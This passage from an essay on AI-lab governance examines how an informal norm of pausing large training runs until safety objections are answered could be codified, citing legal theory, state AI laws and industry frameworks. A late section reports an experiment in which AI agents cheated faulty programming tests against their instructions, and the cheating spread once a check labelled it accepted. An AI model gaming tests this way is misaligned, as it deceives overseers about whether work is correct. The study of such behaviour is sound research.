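4. A reply counts as an answer if somebody outside the training team wrote it and it gives a test result or a reason that deals with the danger described. If the objector disputes this, the head of safety must decide within two working days.
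5. The head of research may waive clause 2 for a particular run, but must post the reason in the log before the run starts.
6. The computing manager must compare the log with the list of current runs every morning.
7. If a lead has broken clause 2, the computing manager must stop the run until somebody has answered the objection, and the lead must explain the breach in writing to all research staff. After a second breach within a year, the head of research must bar the lead from starting large runs for six months.

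One sentence has become seven clauses, most of which are there to make the others work. Clause 1 would be nearly worthless without the duties in clauses 2 and 4, because, as Ostrom notes, permission to do something becomes a right only if somebody else has a matching duty. Clause 7 is the "or else". The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a guide for researchers who analyse laws and policies this way, treats an "or else" as a further statement nested inside the main one, with its own actor and action. Drafters who follow that approach can't just write "breaches will have consequences". They have to name the person who imposes them.

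The text also has a gap that the staff may not notice for months. Clause 2 covers only starting and resuming a run, so an objection posted on Tuesday, when the run is already under way, doesn't stop it. Under the unwritten norm, a considerate lead would probably have paused the run anyway, but the same lead can now cite the clause as a reason not to.

### Precise rules and open standards

Clause 3 is mostly a precise rule, since anyone who can see the budget can tell whether a run costs more than $1 million. Clause 4 relies on an open standard, a general description that somebody has to apply to each case. Traffic law uses both precise rules, such as a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive safely in fog.

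Precise rules tend to cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. Under clause 3, a $1.2 million repeat of a training run that the lab has done ten times is "large", but a $900,000 run with an entirely new method isn't, unless the model can execute code. The threshold will also go out of date, because a million dollars buys more training every year.

Standards avoid these mistakes if the person applying them has good judgement. But leads can't be sure in advance whether a reply "deals with the danger described", and a new head of safety might be more lenient than the last. A head of safety under pressure can also stretch a standard a long way without openly breaking it.

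*Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, offers a helpful way to choose between a precise rule and a general standard. Rules take more work to write, because the drafters have to settle the details beforehand, whereas standards take more work to apply, because somebody has to settle them in each case. Precision is therefore worth the effort when similar cases come up often. If the lab starts a large run every week, it should define "large" once. Objections come up about once a month and are all different, so a list of acceptable answers would take a long time to write and would still leave out the next case.

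The lab could also add examples to the standard, such as a note in clause 4 that a sandbox test run since the last software update counts as an answer and "thanks, noted" does not. This would rule out the laziest replies without requiring the lab to foresee every objection. Examples would also help outsiders, who can check a cost against an invoice but would need considerable expertise to judge a technical reason.

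### Whether to attach a penalty

The lab could have stopped at clause 6 and relied on disapproval. To show what a penalty adds, Ostrom puts the costs of breaking a norm into the payoffs of a game. Some of these costs are internal, such as guilt, and some come from other people. Applied to the training lead, her approach amounts to saying that the lead will start the run early if

gain from starting > guilt + disapproval + penalty

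Suppose the lead gains 5 points by starting on Monday but loses 2 to guilt and 4 to colleagues' disapproval. Without a penalty, the loss from breaking the norm is 6 points, so the lead waits. A 2-point penalty would raise the loss to 8 and seems to make the norm safer.

But this assumes that guilt and disapproval stay the same. If colleagues feel that a lead who has taken the penalty has settled the matter, their disapproval could fall to 0. The lead would then lose only 4 points by breaking the rule and would start the run, so the penalty would have caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

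Something like this seems to have happened at a group of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000) tested whether a fine would reduce lateness. They recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks. Six of the centres then charged parents 10 shekels per child for being more than ten minutes late, and dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The other four had no fine throughout.

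At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose significantly, to roughly twice what it had been, and didn't come down when the fine ended.

The popular explanation, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave parents new information. Nobody had told them what would happen if they were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would ask them to leave. Once they learned that the penalty was 10 shekels, they could stop worrying. Either explanation could account for why parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, since their guilt might not return and they might remember how mild the penalty had been.

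The difference matters to anyone drafting a penalty. If parents had learned that the centre was lenient, a much larger fine should have worked. If they had stopped seeing lateness as wrong, a larger fine might still have worked, but the centre would have had to rely on the fine alone from then on. The experiment tested only one small fine, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The experiment is also weak evidence for a general law about penalties. Only six centres charged the fine, and parents are customers, whereas a training lead has a career to protect. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call the explanation "intuitively powerful" in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, and its appeal probably helps explain why people repeat the result so confidently. The experiment does show that a penalty can backfire, which is enough reason for a lab to be careful about the kind it chooses.

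Under clause 7, the lab stops the run and the lead has to explain the breach to all the research staff, so that breaches don't have a price. If the lab charged the team's budget $10,000 for each breach, a lead with a launch coming up would happily pay. Stopping the run takes away most of what the lead hoped to gain by starting it. The lead will also hear what the staff think of the breach, so disapproval should stay strong.

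### Where to write it

The same norm can go into several kinds of document, which differ in who can change them and who can act on a breach.

| Place | Who can change the text | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The lab's managers | The lab's managers |
| Published safety framework | The lab, often with its board's approval | The lab, its critics and, in some states, the government |
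| Industry standard | A committee of companies and experts | Customers, insurers and auditors who insist on it |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators and courts |

The seven clauses belong in an internal policy because they mention a particular log and manager, and because the lab will want to fix the gap about Tuesday's objections without waiting for a committee. However, the managers who want a run to start can also rewrite an internal policy. A published framework is harder to rewrite quietly, and an industry standard or a statute is harder still. But a standard or statute has to suit companies organised in very different ways, so it would probably keep little more than clause 2.

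An industry standard also needs some agreement about what good practice is. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI made an early attempt to measure that agreement in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They sent a survey to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey contained 50 statements about what labs working towards artificial general intelligence should do. On average, respondents agreed with each statement. For several practices, including risk assessments before release and third-party model audits, 98% agreed.

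The survey gave later drafters a list to start from, and it showed that people inside and outside the labs agreed on more than might be expected. But agreeing didn't commit the respondents to anything, and people who didn't respond may have been less supportive. The statements were also far from being rules. "Labs should commission outside audits" states an aim but leaves open who at the lab must commission them, how often, and what happens if nobody does. Experts who all agree with the statement could still disagree about each of these details.

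By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked which of nine elements each framework contained:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
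| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

These counts help spot what a company has left out, but two frameworks can include the same element and commit their companies to very different things. For example, all twelve cover accountability. OpenAI's framework allowed any employee to raise concerns about violations and committed the company to tracking and investigating them. This gave employees something close to a right in Ostrom's sense, because the company took on a matching duty. In its framework, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it decided that running the system would unjustifiably increase the risk of catastrophe. xAI was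 already free to do that, so the sentence creates no obligation.

Sorting each commitment by its parts would show such differences. *Governance in Practice* (2026) used a simplified version of the grammar to compare how open-source software projects define people's roles, and a similar study of safety frameworks seems feasible. Such a study would probably find few equivalents of the objection norm. In the accountability passages that METR quotes, several companies give employees a way to report concerns, and NVIDIA describes risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines. None of the passages requires work to wait until somebody has answered an employee's concern.

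### Laws that enforce a company's own text

Some of these frameworks now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address certain topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third-party assessors and internal governance, but the company decides what to promise on each. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

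In the grammar's terms, the company chooses the aim and conditions, and the state supplies the "must" and the "or else". If the invented lab were large enough for SB 53 to apply and included clause 2 in its framework, a lead who started a run too early could put the lab in breach of state law.

New York chose a similar approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

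Letting companies write the text makes sense because they know their own work and legislators would struggle to keep up with it, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A lab that publishes all seven clauses could break the law in many ways, whereas a rival that promises to "take employee concerns seriously" could break it in hardly any. A lawyer would advise the first lab to move its clauses to an internal policy and publish the rival's sentence instead.

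SB 53 only partly counteracts this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can see when a clause disappears. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. Neither provision does much to fix a framework that was vague from the start. Comparisons like METR's could help if customers or investors came to treat vagueness as a bad sign.

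### Measure 8.3 and "healthy risk culture"

The European Union has tried to codify safety culture. Companies can voluntarily sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for managing severe risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way.

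This is a very open standard. It names who must act, but a company could spend years arguing about what a healthy risk culture is and whether a given poster campaign promotes one. The drafters of the Code therefore added seven examples of indicators. In shortened form, they are:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff
- staff can communicate clearly about decisions on severe risks and challenge them
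- the people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks that they reasonably believe

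The list makes the measure much easier to check. An auditor can ask for the survey results, or find out whether anyone lost their job after speaking to a regulator. But the indicators are only examples, and the list ends in "and/or", so a signatory can argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them.

They also differ in how easily a company can fake them. Refraining from retaliation is a definite action that protects people directly. Survey results reflect culture, but a company can raise the scores without improving the culture, such as by letting managers hint that low scores will hurt the team. Heavy use of reporting channels could mean that staff trust them or that a great deal is going wrong.

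METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that METR doesn't present as a recommendation, turns the Code's examples into promises by the company. Some of the results are clear improvements. For example, the template draws on SB 53 to add that anyone who reports a concern will get an update at least once a month. But it also commits the company to regularly surveying staff "and finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns". Promising a particular finding gives the company a reason to avoid asking awkward questions. It could instead promise to run the survey and publish whatever it finds.

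The objection norm fits best under the second indicator but is stricter. A lab where anyone may challenge a decision but nobody ever replies would arguably satisfy that indicator. It would fail the indicator about acting on reports only if an auditor considered the lack of replies inappropriate. Under clause 2, the same lab couldn't start its next large run.

### Whether anyone can install a culture

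An argument by Kroll and colleagues applies to this whole approach. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, they warn against treating culture as an instrument to be deployed. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they compare the mistake to thinking of culture as an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who has power in it, so a company that copies the visible practices of a safe organisation can't expect the same reduction in risk.

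They have some evidence for this. Experiments on team decisions often appoint a devil's advocate, who has little effect when the others know that the dissent is only a role. Documentation can help people work through risks together, but it can also become an expensive ritual that they complete afterwards just to meet a requirement. The same could easily happen at the invented lab, where the log might fill up with short, polite replies from people who hadn't read the objections. To an outsider, the procedure would appear to work perfectly.

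The best reply draws on the same paper. Kroll and colleagues write that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't prevent a disaster. They argue that the outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, so that people don't have to fight about it each time. A company can write such an agreement down.

One example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. If a company decides that a service should be available 99.9% of the time, that leaves an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once that budget is used up, the engineers postpone new features. Leaders can often override this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The company agrees on the rule before anyone knows whose launch it will delay, so nobody has to persuade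 a product manager at the time that reliability matters.

Clause 2 works the same way, and the head of research's public waiver in clause 5 is a milder version of the burdensome override. If the lab also borrowed the written review, waivers would probably become rarer.

Kroll and colleagues don't think the example proves much. Error budgets worked because people campaigned for them inside companies and persuaded leaders to value a long-term reputation for reliability. Leaders of an AI lab have less reason to be persuaded, because the lab loses money as soon as it delays a run and may never find out whether the delay prevented anything. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to bind the company. This is a reason to put at least clause 2 in a published framework, where SB 53 could apply to it.

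The warning therefore seems right about Measure 8.3, because a company can "promote a healthy risk culture" for years without changing any decision. It seems only partly right about the objection norm. A lab that follows clause 2 will hold Monday's run even if its culture hasn't improved and the lead thinks the objection is silly.

The lab may still not follow clause 2. Ostrom allows an "or else" to rest on either another rule or a norm, and the lab soon has no further rule to rely on. Clause 7 obliges the computing manager to stop the run, but there is no penalty for a manager who knowingly lets it continue in launch week. The lab could add one, but then somebody would have to enforce that too. Ostrom suggests that people in the manager's position may act because they fear punishment themselves, are paid to, face pressure from colleagues, or believe in the job. This manager would be stopping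 a powerful colleague's project, and would want to know that the research staff approved. In the survey, 72 of the 120 weren't confident that most of their colleagues thought a run should wait.

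## What changes when a norm has no identifiable rule-giver

The computing manager would find it easier to stop a powerful colleague's run if somebody in authority backed the rule. But the staff of the invented lab drafted the seven clauses on their own initiative. A training lead could reply that the clauses are just a document some colleagues wrote. Quoting clause 7 wouldn't answer this, because the lead doubts whether the clauses have any authority.

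### What custom can't do by itself

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) examined the same difficulty in whole societies. He imagined a community with rules against violence, theft and deception but no legislature, courts or officials. People maintain the rules by criticising and shaming anyone who breaks them. Hart called rules that impose such duties primary rules. He thought only a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live by them alone, and that anywhere else they would show three defects.

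One defect is uncertainty. If people disagree about what a rule covers, they have no authoritative text or official to consult. Another is that the rules are static, changing only as people slowly come to treat something optional as a duty, or stop minding a breach that they used to punish. In the extreme case, nobody could release another person from a duty, because that requires a rule giving them the power to do so. The last defect is inefficient enforcement. People can argue indefinitely about whether somebody broke a rule, and whoever feels wronged has to do the punishing. Hart considered the lack of anyone to settle such arguments much more serious than the lack of organised punishment, and noted that many societies remedied the first long before the second.

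His cure for all three is to add secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules. They raise practical questions for the objection norm:

| Defect | Question at the lab | Hart's remedy | What the seven clauses provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | What is the norm, and who can say? | A rule of recognition, which identifies the group's rules | Nothing |
| Static rules | Who can alter the $1 million threshold? | A rule of change | Only waivers for particular runs (clause 5) |
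| Inefficient enforcement | Did a lead break the norm last month? | A rule of adjudication | A judge for disputed answers (clause 4), but none for disputed breaches |

Suppose a lead plans three runs of $400,000 each, a week apart. Clause 3 counts runs that belong to the same experiment as one run, so together these would count as a large run, but the lead insists that they are three experiments. The head of safety can rule on whether a reply is adequate, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether the runs belong to the same experiment. The computing manager would have to decide alone, and the lead could fairly question the manager's authority to do so.

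Changing the norm is harder still, because nobody has the power to amend it and people can update it only by breaking it. If the threshold no longer made sense in two years' time, leads would start to ignore it for runs that seemed routine, and colleagues would gradually stop complaining. That might be a sensible update, but it would look the same as the normalisation of deviance that preceded the loss of Challenger.

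It is unclear who, if anyone, can excuse a breach of the unwritten norm. A researcher who had objected and then gone on holiday might message the lead to go ahead anyway. A lender can forgive a debt because it is owed to the lender. But a faulty sandbox also endangers other staff and people outside the lab, so it isn't obvious that the objector can excuse the lead. The head of research can't either without a rule like clause 5. A head of research who makes an exception without one is breaking the norm, although people may be afraid to say so.

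Writing the norm down doesn't solve any of this. Hart called it an important step, but he thought the crucial step was acknowledging the text as the proper way to settle doubts about the norm. Until the lab's staff acknowledge the seven clauses in this way, the clauses are one opinion about what the norm requires, and a lead who remembers the practice differently has an equally good claim.

Hart's story is a fable, as Gardner (2013) calls it in *Why Law Might Emerge*, not an account of how any real legal system began. Gardner points out that the people in it might be disappointed, because creating officials doesn't guarantee that the rules become clearer or easier to enforce. He also quotes Hart's warning, later in the book, that organised power can oppress people in ways the simpler arrangement couldn't. At a lab, the comparable danger is a head of research who gains the power to waive the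 norm and then uses it every week.

A team of fifteen researchers who have worked together for years may do better without formal procedures for its norms. But a company that is hiring quickly and changing its methods every few months is nearly the opposite of the community Hart thought could manage on custom alone.

### How lawyers identify a custom

There is no world legislature, so some rules of international law, such as the immunity of serving heads of state from prosecution in foreign courts, come from custom and were never issued by anyone. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains how to identify such rules in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). It requires both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law.

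A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent, though it doesn't need to be old. Acceptance as law means that states follow the practice because they think the law obliges or entitles them to. States roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but no government thinks the law requires it. Lawyers have to establish each element separately, so they can't infer acceptance as law from the practice alone. The two elements resemble Bicchieri's distinction between what people think others do and what they think others expect, except that the expectation has to be a legal one.

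AI labs seem to share a norm that developers assess a new model for severe risks before releasing it, and one could try the test on that norm. There is some evidence of a general practice. Nine of the twelve published frameworks that METR compared covered when and how often the company evaluates its models. But these frameworks are promises, and showing a practice requires evidence of what companies did. The companies that chose to publish a framework may also be more careful than the rest, so they aren't clearly representative.

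The evidence of acceptance is weaker. In GovAI's 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before release, but they were giving personal opinions about what labs should do, not reporting that their companies already felt obliged to do it. New laws have since made this harder to investigate. According to Latham & Watkins' client briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a new model, and most of its requirements overlap with those in California or New York. A company that assesses its model today may be obeying a statute, so its conduct is little evidence of whether it would have felt bound without one.

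Rivals' reactions might help show whether a norm is accepted. The Commission allows states' silence to count as acceptance only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. When an AI company skips an assessment, its competitors may not know, and if they do, their lawyers may advise them to keep quiet.

The test can hardly be applied to the objection norm, because outsiders can't see whether leads at other labs wait for answers, and none of the accountability passages that METR quotes requires them to. So nobody can say with confidence whether the industry has such a custom.

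Even with better evidence, companies would still differ from states, because international law treats states as able to make law through what they do, and nobody has given AI companies that standing. It is also doubtful whether an unorganised industry can have duties at all. Under international law, a state that objects while a custom is forming, and keeps objecting, isn't bound by it. A developer that had always announced that it tests its models after release could claim the same exemption from a safety norm, which would excuse the companies that most needed restraining.

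### Merchants who couldn't define a bale of hay

People in an industry might be expected to know its customs, even if outsiders can't prove them. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, is based on this assumption and requires courts to interpret contracts in light of the trade's unwritten customs, or usages.

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein doubted that these customs existed in the form the law assumes. In *The Myth of Trade Usages* (2018), she studied four industries from the early twentieth century: hay, grain and feed, textiles, and silk. She chose them because customs would have had the best chance of developing where merchants dealt with each other repeatedly, over many years, in similar transactions. In each industry, trade associations had set up private arbitration and tried to write down the customs for the arbitrators to apply. Writing them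 down should have been quick if the merchants already shared them.

Most of the industries took years to reach agreement. Hay merchants couldn't agree on what a bale was. A large bale in New York was different from a large bale in the western states, and some merchants defined a bale by size while others defined it by weight. When someone proposed that buyers request certain freight charges within a reasonable time, another merchant complained "that 'reasonable time' business will not tell anything". The more definite deadlines proposed included nine months, fifteen days, and ten days after payment of the freight bills.

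The textile merchants had worked within about three blocks of each other in Manhattan for over thirty years, yet they needed eighteen years to produce 39 pages of rules. Disputes about key terms took another twenty years to begin to subside.

In a survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s, 72% said there were unwritten practices they expected their trading partners to follow, but none could at first give an example. After further prompting, 65% offered something. Half of those examples were already in the industry's written rules, and most of the others were maxims such as "My word is my bond". An investigator at an AI lab who hears that "everyone here knows how we handle objections" should therefore ask several people separately how they handle them.

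Courts have not done much better at finding customs. For *Custom in the Courts* (2015), Bernstein studied cases from 1970 to 2007 in which someone relied on a trade usage. In just over half of the trials that found a trade usage, the only evidence was testimony from the parties or their employees. She found no case in which anyone presented statistics on how often merchants followed the practice. In one dispute over a used combine harvester, an employee with forty years in the business was asked whether sellers customarily gave warranties, and his only testimony on the point was "no".

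The studies have attracted good replies. Kraus and Walt, in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (1999), argue that the hay debates are evidence of local customs. A merchant complained that hay graded No. 1 in one region might count as No. 2 in another, which suggests that each region had a fairly clear idea of what the grades meant. They also argue that a vague custom is still a custom. The merchants disagreed about whether a carload was ten tons or twelve, but presumably nobody would have accepted eight. Charny, in *The New Formalism in Contract* (1999), likewise thinks that there were many local customs, and that they clashed when railways and national firms joined the local markets together, more so where the customs were richer.

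Kraus and Walt add that we can infer little about trade today from early twentieth-century evidence. The Amarillo survey partly addresses this objection, but it covers one trade in one area. Bernstein cautions that her findings may not be extensive enough to disprove the law's assumptions.

Both sides' evidence fits the view that customs are clear among people who deal with each other every week and become less clear as the group grows. An AI lab would then probably have definite norms within each team, looser ones across the company, and very few that it shares in detail with competitors. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of phrases such as "the industry's safety norms".

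### Norms for colleagues and norms for court

Even merchants who share a custom may not want a court to enforce it. Bernstein distinguishes the norms people follow to preserve a good relationship from those they want a judge to apply after it breaks down. Kraus and Walt illustrate this with horse sellers who routinely take back a lame horse and refund the price. Every seller would testify that the refund is a favour. They can be generous because they could insist on the contract if a customer started to take advantage of them.

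Bernstein found that merchants' own arbitrators seem to respect this distinction. They work in the trade and should know its customs, but they consult those customs only when neither the contract nor the written trade rules cover the issue. Even then, they treat a custom only as evidence of what a sensible rule would be. Kraus and Walt reply that most regular commercial behaviour reflects what merchants believe they owe each other, so courts would not often mistake favours for duties. Charny warns against treating the arbitrators as a model for judges, because trade associations had expert arbitrators, trained their members in the rules, and could expel anyone who ignored them.

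Something similar could happen at a lab. A lead may often delay a run over a vague worry because a delay does little harm and keeps the team happy. If the lab then promises in its published framework that leads will always do so, ignoring a vague worry could put the company in breach of California law. Its lawyers would want to define "worry" narrowly, and the lead might become less accommodating. This is a good reason not to turn every considerate habit into a commitment.

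The comparison is limited because the objection norm mainly protects people who have no part in the arrangement, such as the users of a company that an escaped model might attack. A buyer and a seller can reasonably agree to keep a favour unenforceable because they are the ones who gain or lose by it. Labs and their staff may also prefer to keep their norm informal, but their preference should carry less weight.

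### Laws that rely on what the industry accepts

Despite these difficulties, recent AI rules rely on industry custom. The AI Office's Code of Practice defines "best practice" as what providers of the riskiest general-purpose models accept at a given time as the best ways to assess and reduce severe risks. The Illinois law that Latham & Watkins describe requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices", along with national and international ones. California's SB 53 has a similar clause.

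Legislators understandably refer to accepted practice, because techniques for testing models change faster than statutes and such a reference stays current without amendment. But somebody still has to find out what the industry accepts, and neither the Code's definition nor the Illinois clause creates a register of accepted practices or names a body to keep one. A developer can therefore choose which practices to describe as the consensus, and an auditor will have trouble finding a firm benchmark in either text.

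CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate the practices that will shape expectations worldwide. If so, the standard will also be somewhat circular, because companies will learn good practice from a Code that defines it by what companies do. Careful companies could raise the standard this way, but the definition doesn't prevent all of them from lowering it together.

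The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, faced that possibility in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather warnings that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually careful enough, but he thought that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and one tug line already supplied them.

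By this reasoning, evidence that every AI lab does something shows that the practice is normal and feasible, but not that it is safe enough. If no lab regularly tested the automatic stops on its training runs, a court could still find that they all should have. If one lab did test them, at little cost, the others would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable. The Code partly allows for this by calling for a "state-of-the-art" framework from signatories, a term it uses for work that goes beyond best practice. But somebody with authority has to decide whether common practice is good enough. Hand, as a judge, could rule that the tug companies' custom wasn't, whereas a worried researcher who says the same thing about AI is offering an opinion.

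### A bad practice that nobody issued

A harmful practice can also become common without anyone deciding that it should. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Every agent's instructions forbade this kind of cheating.

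Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, which included the cheats. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

No person or agent had announced that cheating was allowed. The label seems to have worked as permission, even though it contradicted the written instructions. In another experiment, all the agents saw the same cheat. When the record listed the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%, so a correction from something like an authority helped, but most agents still copied the cheat.

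Cheating also spread without any label. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. But warnings were less effective once a cheat had passed the check. In a separate experiment on teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was labelled accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

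Vaid concludes that the automated check "provided the group norm". This uses "norm" loosely, because the experiments don't show that any agent blamed its teammates for being honest. Vaid acknowledges that the record may also have helped simply by showing agents how to cheat. The results depend on the model too. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. No agent cheated on the second problem in the networks.

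The experiments tested AI systems on programming puzzles, so they can't show how a lab's staff would behave. They show that a practice can spread through a group whose members all have a written rule against it, and that a routine label can outweigh the rule. The nearest equivalent to that label at the invented lab would be a scheduling system that marks a run as "cleared" whenever the objection log contains any reply. Leads might soon learn from this label that "thanks, noted" is good enough, although nobody at the lab decided that.

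### Judgement, disagreement and authority

Written rules fall short in several ways, which need different remedies.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced researcher may read a reply to an objection and sense that its author hasn't understood the danger, without being able to state a general test for this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Kraus and Walt make a similar point about traders, whose specialised terms can have implications that are difficult even to bring to mind, "let alone commit to paper", until a particular case comes up. Adding more clauses won't help much, but the lab can pass on this judgement by having new staff review objections alongside experienced colleagues. It can also appoint someone with this judgement to decide hard cases, as clause 4 does.

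Spelling out terms also takes effort. Kraus and Walt argue that the best way of interpreting contracts keeps down the combined cost of writing the terms and of courts misreading them. For merchants, this may favour short contracts full of trade terms. At a lab, a misreading could let a dangerous run go ahead, so the text is worth more effort than a merchant would put into a contract.

A written norm can also hide disagreement. The whole staff might vote for clause 4 because "a reason that deals with the danger described" sounds right, even though half think the reason must satisfy the objector and half think any serious reply will do. The disagreement would come out during the first launch week. To find it earlier, the drafters could show 20 colleagues the same five replies and ask which count as answers. If 19 accept a fresh sandbox test but the group splits 11 to 9 over "we used the same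 setup in March without trouble", the lab has no shared norm about replies of that kind, and somebody will have to choose one.

Settling on one version of a norm takes authority, which a text can't supply for itself. The American lumber industry couldn't agree on the dimensions of a two-by-four, the standard piece of building timber that many people knew didn't measure two inches by four. The measurements differed between West and South, between wet wood and dry, and between the mill and the lumber yard. According to Bernstein, the trade associations eventually asked the federal government to decide, and it adopted a product standard in 1964. The government picked an answer that builders could rely on, rather than discovering the true custom.

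### What a board gains and changes by adopting the norm

Unlike an industry, a company already has bodies that can make decisions for it. If the lab's board of directors adopts the seven clauses as company policy, the computing manager can tell an angry lead that the board requires the run to stop. The lead can no longer dismiss the clauses as some colleagues' opinion, and outsiders can treat a breach as a violation of the company's own rule.

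The board could fill the gaps in Hart's scheme with a short resolution:

- The version in the company's policy register is the official text.
- The head of safety decides what the clauses mean and whether somebody has broken them, and publishes each decision to the staff.
- Only the board may amend the clauses, after giving the research staff two weeks to comment.
- The head of research must report every waiver to the board each quarter.
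- The clauses are a minimum, and leads should still pause for serious concerns that the clauses don't cover.

The rule about amendments stops managers who want a run to start from rewriting the policy themselves. The requirement to report waivers deals with Hart's worry about organised power, at least if the directors read the reports. The last point covers the gap about Tuesday's objections.

Adoption would also help with the problem the survey found. The 72 people who weren't confident that their colleagues wanted runs to wait would at least know that the board did. But they wouldn't know what their colleagues thought, so the lab should announce the survey results as well.

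In exchange, the norm becomes easier to abolish, because the directors can repeal the policy in one meeting, perhaps when a competitor is about to release a better model. They can also weaken it less visibly by appointing a lenient head of safety.

People's reasons for following the norm may change too. Leads used to wait because they and their colleagues thought starting early was wrong. After adoption they may wait because it is policy, and colleagues who once complained about an early start may leave that to the computing manager. The day-care experiment in Haifa suggests that an official consequence can displace a moral one. The board can't prevent this by resolution, because requiring people to wait doesn't make them mind when somebody starts early.

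After adoption, the lab has both a board policy and an informal norm held by the staff. The two may support each other for years without anyone noticing the difference, which would become visible if a later board repealed the policy. The practice could continue if staff still thought badly of leads who ignored objections, but it would probably end if they had come to see it as the board's business.

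## Whether a lab, a team or the industry can hold a duty

Suppose that a month after the board adopts the seven clauses, a training lead starts a large run while an objection is open. A newspaper reports that the lab broke its own safety rule. It isn't obvious who "the lab" is, because the lead started the run, the computing manager missed it, the board had adopted the rule, and the research staff had upheld the rule for years before that.

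A group can have a norm without being able to have a duty. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on the members' expectations and preferences, so the group doesn't need a way to make decisions together. A duty is a demand on somebody, who is at fault if they ignore it without a good excuse. Many philosophers think only an agent can be at fault, so they ask which groups are agents.

### What makes a group an agent

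Peter French, an early defender of the view that companies are moral agents, looked for what he called a corporate internal decision structure: an organisation chart, which shows who has authority over what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. If a manager with the right authority signs a contract, the company has signed it, but a manager who has been dismissed no longer has that authority.

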